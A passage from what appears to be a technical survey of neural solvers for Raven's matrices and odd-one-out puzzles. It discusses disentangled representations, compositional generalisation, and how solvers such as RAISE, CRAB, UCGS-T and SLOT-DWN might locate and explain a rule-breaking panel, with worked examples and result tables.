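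Two findings from the 2019 data fit the explanation less well. Van Steenkiste and colleagues found that DCI was almost as good a predictor as the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores. In the newer runs it was much weaker and fell below SAP, so an explanation based on those runs can't account for the earlier correlation. Reconstruction error also became the best predictor by 100,000 steps in the 2019 data, but the newer solvers stopped at 10,000, so they provide no evidence about why. That change is still compatible with the explanation, since a solver that has trained for longer should depend less on how easy the information is to extract and more on whether the representation contains it.

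The 2019 study included a linear classifier, and its accuracy correlated positively with solver accuracy. Nai and colleagues argue that this measurement underestimated informativeness. The 2019 classifier learned to recognise each attribute value separately. Theirs chooses among all the values at once, and its accuracy was higher and correlated more strongly with solver accuracy. When they used a more powerful, nonlinear classifier, the correlation was weaker because almost every encoder scored well.

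The "informativeness" that predicted solver accuracy in this last result was explicitness, one of the three usual criteria for disentanglement. The 2024 study is therefore good evidence that a solver doesn't need modular or compact codes, but not that the form of the representation is irrelevant.

Linear accuracy, like *R*², can't distinguish encoder A from encoder B, even though only A has a code that can be called "brightness". The first layer of *g* can undo B's mixing, so a WReN can solve the same puzzles with either encoder.

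### Unseen combinations of attributes

In both studies, the same generator produced the training and test puzzles. Disentanglement might be more useful for unfamiliar panels. If an encoder has learned "square" and "on the right" as separate concepts, it should in principle recognise a square on the right even if all its training squares were on the left. Rule-breaking panels are likely to contain combinations not seen in training.

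In *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), Montero, Bowers and colleagues tested this without puzzles. They trained autoencoders to combine two images, for example by taking the shape from one and everything else from the other. This task led many of the models to separate the attributes very well. The researchers left certain combinations out of training. For example, the training images included squares in the left half and other shapes in the right half, but no squares in the right half.

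The models failed on attribute combinations missing from the training set. Given a square on the right, they typically drew an ellipse in the correct position. The codes were already wrong before decoding and had moved towards combinations from the training set. Encoders trained directly on the true attribute values made similar errors, even though they had a separate output for each attribute.

Models handled some missing combinations well, such as floor and wall colours they had never seen together. Montero and colleagues suggest that this is because the floor and wall occupy different pixels, so the encoder can infer each colour independently. Shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, so the encoder has to learn how they interact. Two other models, one with discrete codes and one designed to capture more of the structure of transformations, also failed on unseen combinations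 of attributes that affect the same pixels.

Such an error could produce the wrong explanation of a rule violation. Suppose that every panel should contain a square on the left, and the puzzle maker moves one square to the right. If the encoder represents it as an ellipse on the right, the panel appears to break a rule about shape as well as one about position. An encoder can make this mistake even with an excellent disentanglement score on familiar images, so the score also needs to be checked on the rule-breaking panels.

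Separating the network's computations seems to help more than separating only its outputs. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 models to name the attributes in images from six collections, including I-RAVEN. They varied how closely the test images resembled the training images. Almost every model was perfect on combinations of attributes it had seen in training, but none properly handled attribute values it had never seen. Between these extremes, accuracy generally fell as the test images shared fewer attributes with their nearest training images.

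The best models had a separate subnetwork for each attribute. On unseen combinations from I-RAVEN, a standard network named all the attributes correctly in 11.3% of images, compared with 76.1% for a version with separate subnetworks. That version was several times larger, but size doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gain. A smaller design, with a separate first layer for each attribute and shared layers after that, reached 66.2% with at most 16% more parameters than the standard network. The gains were smaller on some other datasets. On images of cars, the standard network reached 33.9%, the version with separate subnetworks 46.7%, and the smaller design 43.9%.

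These networks all learned from attribute labels and only named attributes, so it is unclear whether their advantage would carry over to a puzzle solver. Even the best network got about a quarter of the unfamiliar I-RAVEN images wrong.

### Unseen rules

A solver may represent every panel correctly and still fail because it hasn't learned the rule. In *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Li (2025) removed all progression puzzles from the I-RAVEN training set, and in a second experiment removed arithmetic puzzles as well. Two of the three solvers worked from images. The third was a transformer that received text listing each object's type, size, colour and angle as separate numbers, so it didn't have to separate them itself.

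The table gives each solver's average accuracy (%) on the rules it trained on and on the rules Li removed. Chance is 12.5%.

| Solver | One removed: trained rules | One removed: omitted rule | Two removed: trained rules | Two removed: omitted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, from text | 92.6 | 47.0 | 93.4 | 31.5 |
| CoPINet, from images | 58.5 | 30.3 | 72.8 | 16.1 |
| Dual-Contrast Network, from images | 56.9 | 36.4 | 77.4 | 23.9 |

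The transformer did best in every column, but its architecture and training also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that separated attributes were the reason. Its steep drop shows that a solver can fail to apply a relation it has never encountered, even with perfectly separated attributes.

For puzzles with a single central object and one relation removed, the transformer predicted 96.9% of the individual values correctly but chose the right answer only 45.3% of the time. Wrong answers often differ from the right one in only one or two values, so a single mistake can lead to the wrong choice. It can also lead to a wrong explanation, since a solver that predicts four attributes well and one badly may report a violation in the one it predicted badly.

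Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, used a less severe test than leaving out a relation entirely. A solver might see "constant number" during training but not "constant shape". They defined 40 rules, each applying a relation to an attribute, and left out five at a time. Four networks, including WReN, learned to identify the other 35 from rows of three panels. In the test, a network received a sample row that followed an omitted rule, plus two other rows, only one of which followed the same rule. Its answer was the row whose representation was closer to the sample's.

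All four networks did better than chance. The Scattering Compositional Learner, which applies the same relational module to different attributes, was the most accurate. On the trials that 25 people also did, its error was 26.8% and theirs was 27.0%. WReN was clearly worse than the best two networks. It had particular difficulty with arithmetic on new attributes, although it had learned the arithmetic rules in its training set well.

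Shang and colleagues explain these errors through the geometry of the networks' representations, in which all the rows that follow one rule form a cloud of points. Errors are rarer when the centres of two clouds are far apart relative to the clouds' size, and when each cloud spreads over many directions but not along the line between the centres. The researchers combine these quantities into a signal-to-noise ratio and use it to predict the error rate. A ratio of 0 gives a predicted error rate of 50%, and a ratio of 1 gives about 16%. The predictions closely matched the measured error rates for all four networks.

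They also found a trade-off in which training moved the centres further apart but squeezed the clouds into fewer directions, mainly those that already distinguished the 35 training rules. Training also drew the clouds for omitted rules into these directions. A network thus tends to represent a new rule in terms of the rules it was trained on. This may be enough to tell two new rules apart without providing a code that identifies either.

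None of these geometric quantities depends on whether individual codes match individual attributes. As with TVAE's triplet term, rotating all the representations together does not change the result, because the test depends only on distances. A network could therefore have ideal geometry for recognising new rules even if none of its codes had a meaning a person could name.

### Accuracy and explainability

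The claim that disentanglement helps with visual reasoning can mean that it makes solvers more accurate or that it makes their choices easier to explain. These studies all tested accuracy or something close to it, such as learning speed or the ability to recognise new combinations, and none checked whether an explanation was correct or faithful.

The evidence against the first claim doesn't apply to the second. Suppose two WReNs are equally accurate, one with encoder A and the other with encoder B, and we want to know whether brightness determined their choices. With A, we can change the brightness code and see whether the choice changes. Changing either of B's codes alters both brightness and size, so we can't use the same experiment to isolate brightness's effect unless we already know how B mixes the two.

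But encoder A doesn't make the solver's choice explainable by itself. The network *g* can mix brightness and size in its first layer, and the sum then merges the comparisons between all the panels, so the final score doesn't show which attribute or pair of panels lowered a candidate's score. The solver may also have learned a shortcut through size. A's separate code would make that shortcut easier to detect but wouldn't prevent it.

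A direct test of the second claim would train the same kind of solver on each of several encoders that have similar linear accuracy but separate attributes to different degrees. Researchers would then change one concept at a time and count how often the solver's choice changed as the explanation predicted. Nai and colleagues' encoders would be a good starting point, since many have similar linear accuracy but different disentanglement scores.

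## Finding the rule-breaking panel from prediction errors

A WReN gives each candidate a single score, but a solver can keep the attributes separate by predicting panels instead. The solver hides one panel, predicts each of that panel's concepts from the remaining panels, and measures each prediction's error. Repeating this for every panel produces a table of errors, with a row for each panel and a column for each concept. Ideally, the largest error identifies both the rule-breaking panel and the attribute in which it breaks the rule.

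RAISE (Rule AbstractIon and SElection), the solver Shi and colleagues presented in 2024, can produce such a table. They designed it to complete matrices and then applied it to odd-one-out puzzles.

### How RAISE predicts a hidden panel

RAISE describes each panel with eight concepts, and each concept is a group of eight latent codes. It predicts a hidden panel in four steps:

1. An encoder converts each visible panel into its eight concepts, without using the other panels.
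2. For each concept, RAISE lays out the panels' codes in a 3×3 grid, with zeros in place of the hidden panel.
3. One small network summarises each row of the grid, and another summarises each column. RAISE averages the row summaries and the column summaries, and a third network uses these averages to choose one of four learned rules for the concept.
4. The chosen rule, itself a small convolutional network, fills in the missing codes from the rest of the grid.

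A decoder can then draw the predicted panel, but finding a violation requires only the codes. Comparing codes is also more reliable than comparing images. When RAISE chose among RAVEN's candidate answers, it averaged 90.0% accuracy by comparing codes and 72.9% by comparing pixels. Pixels also reflect noise, such as object positions, which can vary among correct panels.

RAISE is trained only on correct matrices, with some panels hidden. Training penalises three things: a poor image of the hidden panel, a large distance between its predicted and actual concepts, and a change in the chosen rule when the hidden panel is revealed. Because of the second penalty, panels that follow the rules normally have small prediction errors. The third encourages RAISE to choose the same rule whichever panel is hidden, which matters because a nine-panel puzzle requires nine predictions.

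Most solvers of this kind can fill only the bottom-right corner, so Shi and colleagues tested RAISE at random positions. It had to choose between the right panel and 15 panels from other puzzles. RAISE chose correctly 98.1% of the time in RAVEN's single-object layout and 85.9% of the time in 2×2 grids, where it did worst. Random guessing would give 6.25%. However, panels from other puzzles often differ from the right one in several attributes, so a rough prediction may be enough to identify it. Finding a panel that differs from the right one only in colour is harder.

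All eight concepts use the same four rules, so RAISE can apply a rule to an attribute that never followed it in training. To test this, the researchers removed every single-object puzzle with constant size from the training set and tested RAISE on those puzzles. In a layout with one object inside another, they removed the puzzles in which an attribute of the inner object followed an arithmetic or distribution-of-three rule. RAISE was more accurate than the other solvers in both tests. This is encouraging for explaining rule violations, since a puzzle maker can break any rule in any attribute, but the tests measured only whether RAISE could complete matrices with no broken rules.

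### Why the neighbours share the blame

Suppose that colour should be constant along a row, but the colour codes of its three panels are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. A simple way to predict a hidden panel under this rule is to take the mean of the other two:

| Hidden panel | Actual code | Predicted code | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

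The third panel has the largest error, so the method finds it. The other two panels are correct but also have errors, because the faulty panel contributes to their predictions. With this predictor, each neighbour's error is half as large as the faulty panel's. In a row of five panels, it would be a quarter as large, so the faulty panel would stand out more.

Picking the panel with the largest error is safer than reporting every panel whose error exceeds a fixed threshold. A threshold of 0.3, for example, would flag all three panels.

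Shi and colleagues' example shows the same pattern. In a single-object matrix, they put a black object in the bottom-right panel, where a white one belonged. They then hid each of the nine panels in turn and measured the prediction error for each concept. The largest error was in the bottom-right panel's seventh concept, which represents colour in this layout. The rest of the bottom row also had raised errors in that concept, which the researchers attribute to the wrong panel's influence on closely related positions. No other concept had large errors.

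RAISE is more complicated than the averaging predictor, so the errors at neighbouring panels need not be half as large as the faulty panel's. When RAISE hides the faulty panel, it predicts from eight panels that all follow the rules, as in training. Hiding any other panel leaves the faulty one among the eight, which never happens in training, so these predictions are hard to foresee. The faulty panel can change which rule RAISE chooses, although the two correct rows should usually outweigh it.

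### Rules that leave a tie

Prediction errors don't help with the rules that don't determine which panel is faulty. The next table gives the errors for the earlier rows of object counts, again assuming that the rows above make the rule clear.

| Rule | Faulty row | Error, first panel | Error, second panel | Error, third panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2, 2, 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Progression by one | 2, 3, 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
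| Distribution of 1, 2 and 4 | 4, 1, 4 | 2 | No prediction | 2 |
| Arithmetic (first plus second) | 1, 2, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the progression, each panel's prediction is the average of the values expected from the other two panels. The second panel should be 3 based on the first panel and 4 based on the third, so its prediction is 3.5. The third panel has the largest error only because the rows above fix the step at one. Without those rows, 2, 3 and 5 could equally be a progression with a step of two in which the first panel should be 1.

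Under the distribution rule, the first and third panels are tied. Hiding the second panel leaves two 4s, which no correct row contains, so the rule gives no prediction. Under the arithmetic rule, all three panels are tied. If the rule applies only along rows, a better solver can't break these ties, but the errors can still identify the row and the attribute.

### When the codes mix colour and size

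Training on images alone can't rule out encoder B's 45-degree rotation, in which *u* and *v* are the sum and difference of the colour and size codes, each divided by √2. In this example, size is constant along the row and only the third panel's colour is wrong, as before. The last column is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in *u* and *v*.

| Hidden panel | A: colour | A: size | B: *u* | B: *v* | B: combined |
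|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.35 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Second | 0.35 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Third | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.7 |

The error of 0.7 in colour becomes 0.7/√2, or about 0.49, in each of B's codes. The third panel still has the largest error, and its combined error is the same as for encoder A because a rotation preserves distances. But B's columns no longer show which attribute broke the rule, since an error of 0.7 in size would produce the same numbers.

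A shape that is too light raises both codes, while one that is too large raises *u* and lowers *v*, so the signs of the errors would differ. Someone who knew how B mixes the attributes could use the signs to name the right attribute, but finding out how B mixes them requires panels with known attributes.

The method can still find the panel if each attribute is constant or changes by a fixed step, because B's codes are then also constant or change by a fixed step. With distribution of three, it generally can't. Suppose colour and size each take the values 1, 2 and 4 in every row, but the order can vary between rows. In one row, colours 1, 2, 4 and sizes 1, 2, 4 add up to 2, 4, 8. In another, colours 2, 4, 1 and the same sizes add up to 3, 6, 5. The code *u* is proportional to these sums, so it doesn't take the same three values in every row, and a solver that predicts *u* separately will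 make large errors even in a correct matrix.

Mixing can also hide the panel when one attribute varies at random. Keep the colours at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, but let the sizes be 0, 1 and 0.5:

| Hidden panel | A: colour | A: size | B: *u* | B: *v* | B: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Second | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Third | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.7 |

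Size follows no rule, so with encoder A one can ignore the size column and pick the third panel from the colour column. With encoder B, the third panel doesn't have the largest error in any column. Most puzzles contain some distracting variation, so separating the attributes matters for finding the panel as well as for naming the attribute that breaks the rule.

### How rule labels give the concepts their names

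RAISE avoids encoder B's problem partly because it is trained with rule labels. A label lists the rule for each attribute of a puzzle in a fixed order, for example "constant, progression, constant" for type, size and colour. It doesn't give the attributes' values in any panel. In the four layouts without grids, RAISE needed labels for only 5% of the training puzzles, or about 300 per layout.

For each batch of puzzles, training finds the best one-to-one match between the attributes in the labels and RAISE's concepts. Suppose that colour is constant and size progresses in one puzzle, while colour progresses and size is constant in the next. A concept that is constant in the first puzzle and progresses in the second fits the labels for colour. Both of encoder B's codes would progress in both puzzles, so neither would fit the labels for colour or size. Training on the labels therefore favours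 encoder A, even though the labels contain no colour or size values.

The matching leaves some concepts unnamed. They may be empty, or they may store an attribute that the labels don't mention, such as random rotation in RAVEN. Shi and colleagues found that RAISE didn't assign its rotation concepts to any labelled attribute. A user can ignore the columns for unnamed concepts in the error table.

The published example doesn't show that RAISE can find nameable concepts by itself. RAISE learned from the images what colour looks like, but the labels indicated that some attribute followed a particular rule in each labelled puzzle.

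The paper gives no detection rate for odd-one-out puzzles. Its main text shows one example, and its appendix adds examples from other layouts. The replaced panel is always at the bottom right. Although RAISE never trained on such puzzles, its errors might differ between positions, for example because a corner panel has three direct neighbours in the grid and the centre panel has eight.

### Earlier solvers that used no rule labels

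Two earlier solvers from the same group, LGPP (2021) and CLAP (2023), already predicted each concept separately and could fill in a panel at any position, so in principle they could produce the same kind of error table. Neither needed rule labels or wrong answers for training. However, both model how a concept changes across the matrix as a random function, and they were designed for continuous attributes. On RAVEN's single-object matrices, CLAP chose the right answer 30.4% of the time and LGPP 9.2%, which is below the 12.5% expected by chance. A large error in their predictions would therefore be more likely to come from the solver's own inaccuracy than from a broken rule in the puzzle.

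*Abstracting Concept-Changing Rules for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrix Problems* (Shi, Li and Xue, 2023) presents the next solver, CRAB, which also avoids rule labels and was far more accurate on discrete attributes. For each concept, CRAB compares the visible panels in pairs and summarises the comparisons in a vector that represents the rule. It combines this vector with the visible panels' codes to predict the hidden panel. During training it also groups the rule vectors into clusters, so that puzzles with the same rule for a concept tend to share a cluster.

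The table below gives accuracy on RAVEN's four layouts without grids. The transformer is a baseline that represents each panel as a whole instead of as separate concepts.

| Layout | RAISE, 5% rule labels (%) | RAISE, no labels (%) | CRAB, no labels (%) | Transformer, no labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 99.2 | 30.2 | 96.6 | 98.4 |
| Side by side | 98.5 | 47.9 | 93.9 | 67.0 |
| One above the other | 99.3 | 87.0 | 95.3 | 60.9 |
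| One inside the other | 97.6 | 96.9 | 94.6 | 14.5 |

Without labels, RAISE's accuracy falls by 69 points in the single-object layout, the one in the published example, but barely changes when one object is inside another. The transformer's 98.4% on single objects shows that a solver can predict those panels well without separating their attributes. Such a solver might well find the rule-breaking panel too, but it would have no separate errors to identify which attribute broke the rule.

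CRAB's published error table lists errors for candidate answers rather than for panels. The solver predicts the bottom-right panel once and measures each candidate's distance from that prediction in every concept. In the example, the right answer is close to the prediction in every concept, while one wrong answer is far from it in the size concept and another in the type concept. This shows what is wrong with a candidate, but not which of nine visible panels breaks the rule. Since CRAB can predict a panel at any position, one could hide each panel in turn, as with RAISE.

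Once CRAB is trained, Shi and colleagues name its concepts by matching them to known attributes, comparing variances much as the FactorVAE score does. The attributes are needed only for evaluation, so this is a fairer test of whether a solver can discover concepts. CRAB doesn't always learn one concept per attribute. In 2×2 grids, it spread the number and position of objects over several concepts.

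The researchers also suggest that a larger distance can sometimes indicate a more serious violation. This makes sense for size or colour, which have an order, but it is doubtful for type, because nothing in a puzzle makes replacing a triangle with a pentagon worse than replacing it with a square.

CRAB could answer accurately without grouping the rules correctly. The researchers compared its clusters with RAVEN's rule labels, using a score that is about 0 for random clusters and 1 for perfect agreement. The average was 0.73 for single objects but only 0.39 for one object inside another, even though CRAB answered 94.6% of those puzzles correctly. The researchers suspect the concepts in that layout are entangled. Colour still scored 0.99, while size scored 0.18, so an explanation that names colour would probably be more trustworthy than one that names size.

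The score isn't a direct measure of entanglement, however. CRAB sometimes puts increasing and decreasing progressions into different clusters, which lowers the score even though the distinction is real.

### A detection rate, but no concepts

The closest thing to a detection rate for RAISE comes from a later solver, the Unified Conditional Generative Solver (UCGS), presented in *Beyond Task-Specific Reasoning* (Shi, Li and Xue, 2025). UCGS uses probabilities instead of distances. It estimates how probable each panel is given all the others and picks the least probable as the odd one out.

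They justify this with a short proof. Let *P* be the whole puzzle, *x*ᵢ the hidden panel and *P*₋ᵢ the remaining panels. By the definition of conditional probability,

*p*(*x*ᵢ | *P*₋ᵢ) = *p*(*P*)/*p*(*P*₋ᵢ).

The numerator is the same for every panel, so the least probable panel is the one whose removal leaves the most probable remainder. Only removing the odd panel leaves a remainder that follows the rule, and the proof assumes that any other remainder has a probability close to zero.

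That assumption fails in the arithmetic row 1, 2, 4, where removing any one panel leaves two that could belong to a correct row. The proof therefore covers only rules for which a violation can be traced to one panel. Neither distances nor probabilities can break the ties in other cases.

Unlike distances, probabilities take normal variation into account. In the row 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, suppose colour codes usually scatter around the row's true value with a standard deviation of 0.1, and all true values are equally likely beforehand. The third panel is then about 200,000 times less probable than either neighbour. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it is only about 1.6 times less probable. The distances are the same in both cases, but they are strong evidence of a violation only in the first.

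UCGS-T, the version that Shi and colleagues tested, divides each image into patches and represents each patch by an entry from a learned list. It derives concepts from the patches, predicts the hidden panel's concepts separately, and uses them to estimate the probability of each patch. Multiplying these probabilities gives only one number per panel, so the method can identify which panel breaks a rule but not which attribute does.

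In UCGS-T, a large distance between the predicted and actual concepts might not indicate a violation. UCGS-T's training evaluates only the predicted patches and does not penalize a mismatch between concepts, so comparing concepts as in RAISE may not reveal the rule-breaking panel.

The researchers trained UCGS-T to complete RAVEN and PGM matrices without rule labels. They then tested it on 14,000 odd-one-out puzzles made from RAVEN's seven layouts and on the G1 puzzles, which have four or five panels. The simpler transformer in the table uses the same patches but doesn't predict separate concepts.

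| Task | UCGS-T (%) | Simpler transformer (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing RAVEN matrices | 64.6 | 21.0 | 12.5 |
| Finding the odd panel, RAVEN | 33.6 | 35.8 | 11.1 |
| Finding the odd panel, G1 | 30.4 | 30.5 | 22.5 |

UCGS-T finds the odd panel in RAVEN three times as often as chance, but still misses it in two out of three puzzles. Surprisingly, it finds slightly fewer odd panels than the simpler transformer, even though it completes three times as many matrices correctly. Being good at completing matrices is evidently not enough to be good at finding the odd panel. One possible reason is that completion always starts from correct panels, whereas eight of the nine predictions in an odd-one-out puzzle use the faulty panel as input.

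These figures are a reason not to infer a high detection rate from RAISE's 99.2% accuracy at completing single-object matrices. They can't be taken as RAISE's own detection rate, because RAISE learned from rule labels and compares separate concepts, and because the figures include the noisy grids.

The RAVEN test again always puts the odd panel at the bottom right. If UCGS-T tends to give that position a low probability in correct matrices too, some of its successes are due to the panel's position rather than the violation. Running it on correct matrices would test for this bias. Without the bias, it should pick the bottom-right panel about one time in nine.

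### Looking for the missing rule

Another approach is to look for a rule that has disappeared. *GenVP* (Basioti, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) predicts the rule for each attribute of a completed matrix. To choose an answer, the solver puts each candidate in the gap and picks the one that gives the matrix the most rules.

GenVP first divides each panel's codes into rule-relevant and irrelevant ones, and uses only the relevant ones to predict the rules. This should help with noise such as random rotation. GenVP then combines predictions made from the whole matrix, the matrix without one panel, two of the three rows, and summaries of the rows.

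GenVP uses these predictions to choose answers, but they could also help to locate a violation. Suppose a correct matrix has rules for type, size and colour, and the faulty one has rules only for type and size. The missing rule identifies colour as the problem without comparing distances. Hiding one panel at a time could then identify the panel that breaks it. In the row 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, only hiding the third panel should restore the colour rule. An arithmetic rule would still produce a tie, because hiding any panel in the row would restore it.

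Basioti and colleagues criticize RAISE for having trouble with noisy puzzles, a weakness already visible in its results on grids. They also object that if RAISE selects the wrong rule for a concept, it will apply that rule anyway and predict the wrong value. In an odd-one-out puzzle, this could produce a large error in a panel that breaks no rule.

They also found that RAISE was unstable in training and generalised poorly to unfamiliar puzzles, while GenVP did better than earlier solvers in 22 of 24 such tests. RAISE had done well on combinations of rules and attributes left out of training, but the GenVP tests were broader, which may explain the difference. They included new attribute values, new rules and transfer between data sets. Each group also compared its own solver with rivals, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

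Unlike RAISE, GenVP trains on faulty matrices, contrasting the correct matrix with versions that contain wrong answers. That might make it better at recognising violations. However, the wrong answers always go in the bottom-right corner, so GenVP could learn to associate violations with that corner. It also needs rule labels for its predictions to refer to named attributes, so it doesn't solve the problem of discovering the concepts.

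### Measuring detection

Anyone with a puzzle generator can produce the missing detection rates for RAISE or CRAB. With the single-object layout and the constant and progression rules recommended earlier, the test could go as follows:

1. Generate correct matrices and compute their error tables. Record the mean and standard deviation of the error for each position and concept.
2. Change one attribute of one panel in each of a new set of matrices, using all nine positions equally often.
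3. Compute the error tables for the faulty matrices. Subtract the usual mean from each error and divide by the usual standard deviation.
4. Pick the largest result among the concepts that have a name, and compare its panel and attribute with the maker's record.

Step 3 matters because some concepts are always harder to predict than others. Suppose size errors average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and colour errors average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05. In a faulty matrix, a size error of 0.6 is one standard deviation above normal, while a colour error of 0.3 is five. Picking the largest error would therefore identify size in the raw table but colour in the adjusted one. Using a separate mean and standard deviation for each position also corrects for any general tendency for corner panels to have larger errors.

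The test should measure how often the method finds the rule-breaking panel and how often it finds both the panel and the attribute that breaks the rule. With nine panels and three attributes, random guessing would find the panel 11.1% of the time and both 3.7% of the time. The test should also include matrices with no violation, since some panel always has the largest error. With a threshold on the adjusted error, the method can report no violation, and the test can measure how often it raises false alarms on these matrices.

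Repeating the test with encoders that separate attributes to different degrees would show how separation affects the results. If size is constant or follows a progression, an encoder like B should find the rule-breaking panel about as often as one like A, but name the wrong attribute more often. If size varies at random, an encoder like B should be worse at both finding the panel and naming the attribute.

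## Solvers with explicit objects, attributes and rules

The error tables described so far work best when each panel holds a single object. With several objects, separate codes for colour and size don't record which colour belongs to which shape. Suppose every panel should contain a large white square and a small black circle, but in one panel the square is black and the circle white. That panel still has one white and one black shape, one large and one small, so its list of attribute values matches those of the other panels. "One shape is black" is true of every panel and doesn't identify the error. To explain the error correctly, the solver has to report that the square is black, which requires separating the objects first and then the attributes of each.

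### Slot attention

The usual way to separate objects without labels is slot attention, a method from 2020 that gives each object its own vector, called a slot. It works as follows in the solvers that Eren and colleagues describe:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors and adds information about each vector's position.
2. The method creates a fixed number of slots with random starting values.
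3. At each grid location, it compares the features with every slot and converts the match scores into shares that add up to 1. The slots therefore compete for each location. If two slots have scores of 2 and 0, their shares are 88% and 12%.
4. Each slot collects a weighted average of the features at the locations it has won, and a small recurrent network uses this average to update the slot.
5. Steps 3 and 4 run several times, typically three.
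6. A decoder draws each slot as a separate image with a mask, then combines these into one picture. Training reduces the difference between this picture and the original.

The competition separates the objects, but nothing in the procedure separates the attributes within a slot, so a slot of 64 numbers can mix colour and size as encoder B does. The slots also have no fixed order, so the same slot may hold the square in one panel and the circle in the next.

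### Comparing slots

STSN passes the slots to a transformer, which scores each candidate answer. OCRA instead gives its transformer pairwise comparisons of the objects, along with information about where the objects are. Each comparison is the dot product of two objects' feature vectors after a learned projection. A dot product measures similarity without recording what the objects look like, so the comparison should also work for unfamiliar shapes. Slot-Abstractors replace the transformer with layers designed to handle several rules at once and more than a hundred objects.

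OCRA compares objects by taking dot products of their projected codes, which helps it generalise but makes the comparisons less useful for explanation. Suppose three objects have colour and size codes of (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the projection leaves them unchanged. The first object differs from the second only in colour and from the third only in size. Both dot products are 0, so the comparison shows that two objects differ but not in which attribute.

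In *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, Puebla and Bowers (2024) tested how well such solvers had learned the relation "same". They trained each model on one set of line drawings and tested it on 13 sets of shapes that looked different. The table gives the average accuracy on the new shapes (guessing would score 50%). ResNet-50 is a standard image network, and the Relation Network compares slots in pairs.

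| Task | ResNet-50 (%) | Slots with Relation Network (%) | OCRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two shapes matches a third? | 65.1 | 81.7 | 83.4 |
| Are two shapes the same? | 68.9 | 67.2 | 73.9 |
| Do two pairs show the same relation? | 66.3 | 50.0 | 65.4 |
| Which of two pairs shows the same relation as a third? | 62.6 | 50.0 | 62.5 |

Slots help with the simplest task, but OCRA's advantage disappears when the task is to compare relations. The researchers also mapped which pixels affected the choices. OCRA's choices depended mainly on pixels in the objects, even in the tasks where it generalised badly, so a map that highlights the right object is weak evidence that the solver used the right relation.

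### SLOT-DWN and its look-up tables

Eren and colleagues' own solver, SLOT-DWN, reasons with look-up tables instead of a transformer. A look-up table lists an output of 0 or 1 for every combination of its inputs, so in principle a person can read it as a logical rule. The solver has five steps:

1. A pretrained slot-attention network, which doesn't change during training, converts the image into slots. The solver removes empty slots and sorts the rest from top to bottom and left to right.
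2. It compares each number in a slot with five thresholds to produce five bits. With thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the number 0.6 becomes 11100. Similar numbers differ in few bits.
3. For each pair of objects, one table reads the first bit of both, another reads the second bit of both, and so on. A table that returns 1 for the inputs 01 and 10, and 0 for 00 and 11, detects a difference.
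4. A second layer of tables combines the results. Each table reads four bits, and training determines which four.
5. The number of 1s in the final output is the score.

This solver's accuracy depends on separating the objects. When Eren and colleagues replaced the slots with an ordinary encoding of the image, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 57.4% on a task that requires matching one pair of shapes to another by their relation.

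They also introduced an odd-one-out task, Odd-Orientation-Out. In the easy version, each of three panels contains one square, ellipse, triangle or heart. Two shapes are upright and the third is rotated by a random angle. In the hard version, each panel has two objects, and only one object in the odd panel is rotated. The objects' size, position and type can also vary, as distractions. The table gives accuracy after training on 1,000 or 100 puzzles, averaged over three runs. GAMR moves its attention around the image instead of using slots.

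| Solver | Easy, 1,000 (%) | Easy, 100 (%) | Hard, 1,000 (%) | Hard, 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMR | 97.6 | 79.2 | 89.0 | 82.3 |
| OCRA | 90.7 | 56.5 | 93.7 | 43.5 |
| Slot-Abstractor | 92.5 | 34.8 | 93.6 | 34.0 |
| SLOT-DWN | 97.9 | 92.6 | 93.9 | 77.5 |

SLOT-DWN learns much faster than the two transformer-like solvers, which are close to chance (33.3%) in some of the tests with 100 puzzles. But the easy task doesn't require a solver to compare panels. The normal orientation is always upright, so a model that sees one panel at a time can recognise the odd one by its tilt, and Eren and colleagues do feed the panels to SLOT-DWN separately. Tilting the two normal shapes by a shared random angle would make comparison necessary. The task also can't test whether an explanation names the right attribute, because the answer is always orientation.

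After training on only five of 100 icons, SLOT-DWN scored 98.6% at recognising whether two shapes were the same, against 88.0% for OCRA. The icons come from earlier work on a different solver, which Puebla and Bowers found had generalised perfectly on them by using a shortcut. SLOT-DWN may not use the same shortcut, but a different set of shapes would be a better test. On matrices with one rule and unfamiliar shapes, SLOT-DWN scored 83.8%, while Slot-Abstractors scored 92.3%.

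To test whether SLOT-DWN had learned rules, the researchers trained linear classifiers on its bits instead of translating the tables into logical statements. The classifiers had to identify a rule's direction (rows, columns or either diagonal). On unfamiliar shapes, they were right 64.7% of the time using the original slot bits, 72.4% using the output of the first layer of tables and 80.3% using the output of the second. With random tables in the first layer, accuracy was still 70.4%, so most of that layer's gain comes from how it pairs the bits rather than from what the tables learned.

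These classifiers show that the bits contain information about the rule, but not that the tables apply the rule or that the score depends on it. Translating the tables would be more direct, but it would produce statements such as "bit 47 differs between these objects". Someone would still have to find out whether bit 47 means colour, size or some mixture.

### Solvers that represent rules directly

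Another family of solvers has explicit variables for attributes and formulas for rules. PrAE (2021) estimates how probable each attribute value is in each panel, uses these probabilities to infer the rules, and applies the rules to predict the missing panel. It needs labels for the rules in its training puzzles. ALANS (2022) avoids those labels by working out the rules of each puzzle with algebra.

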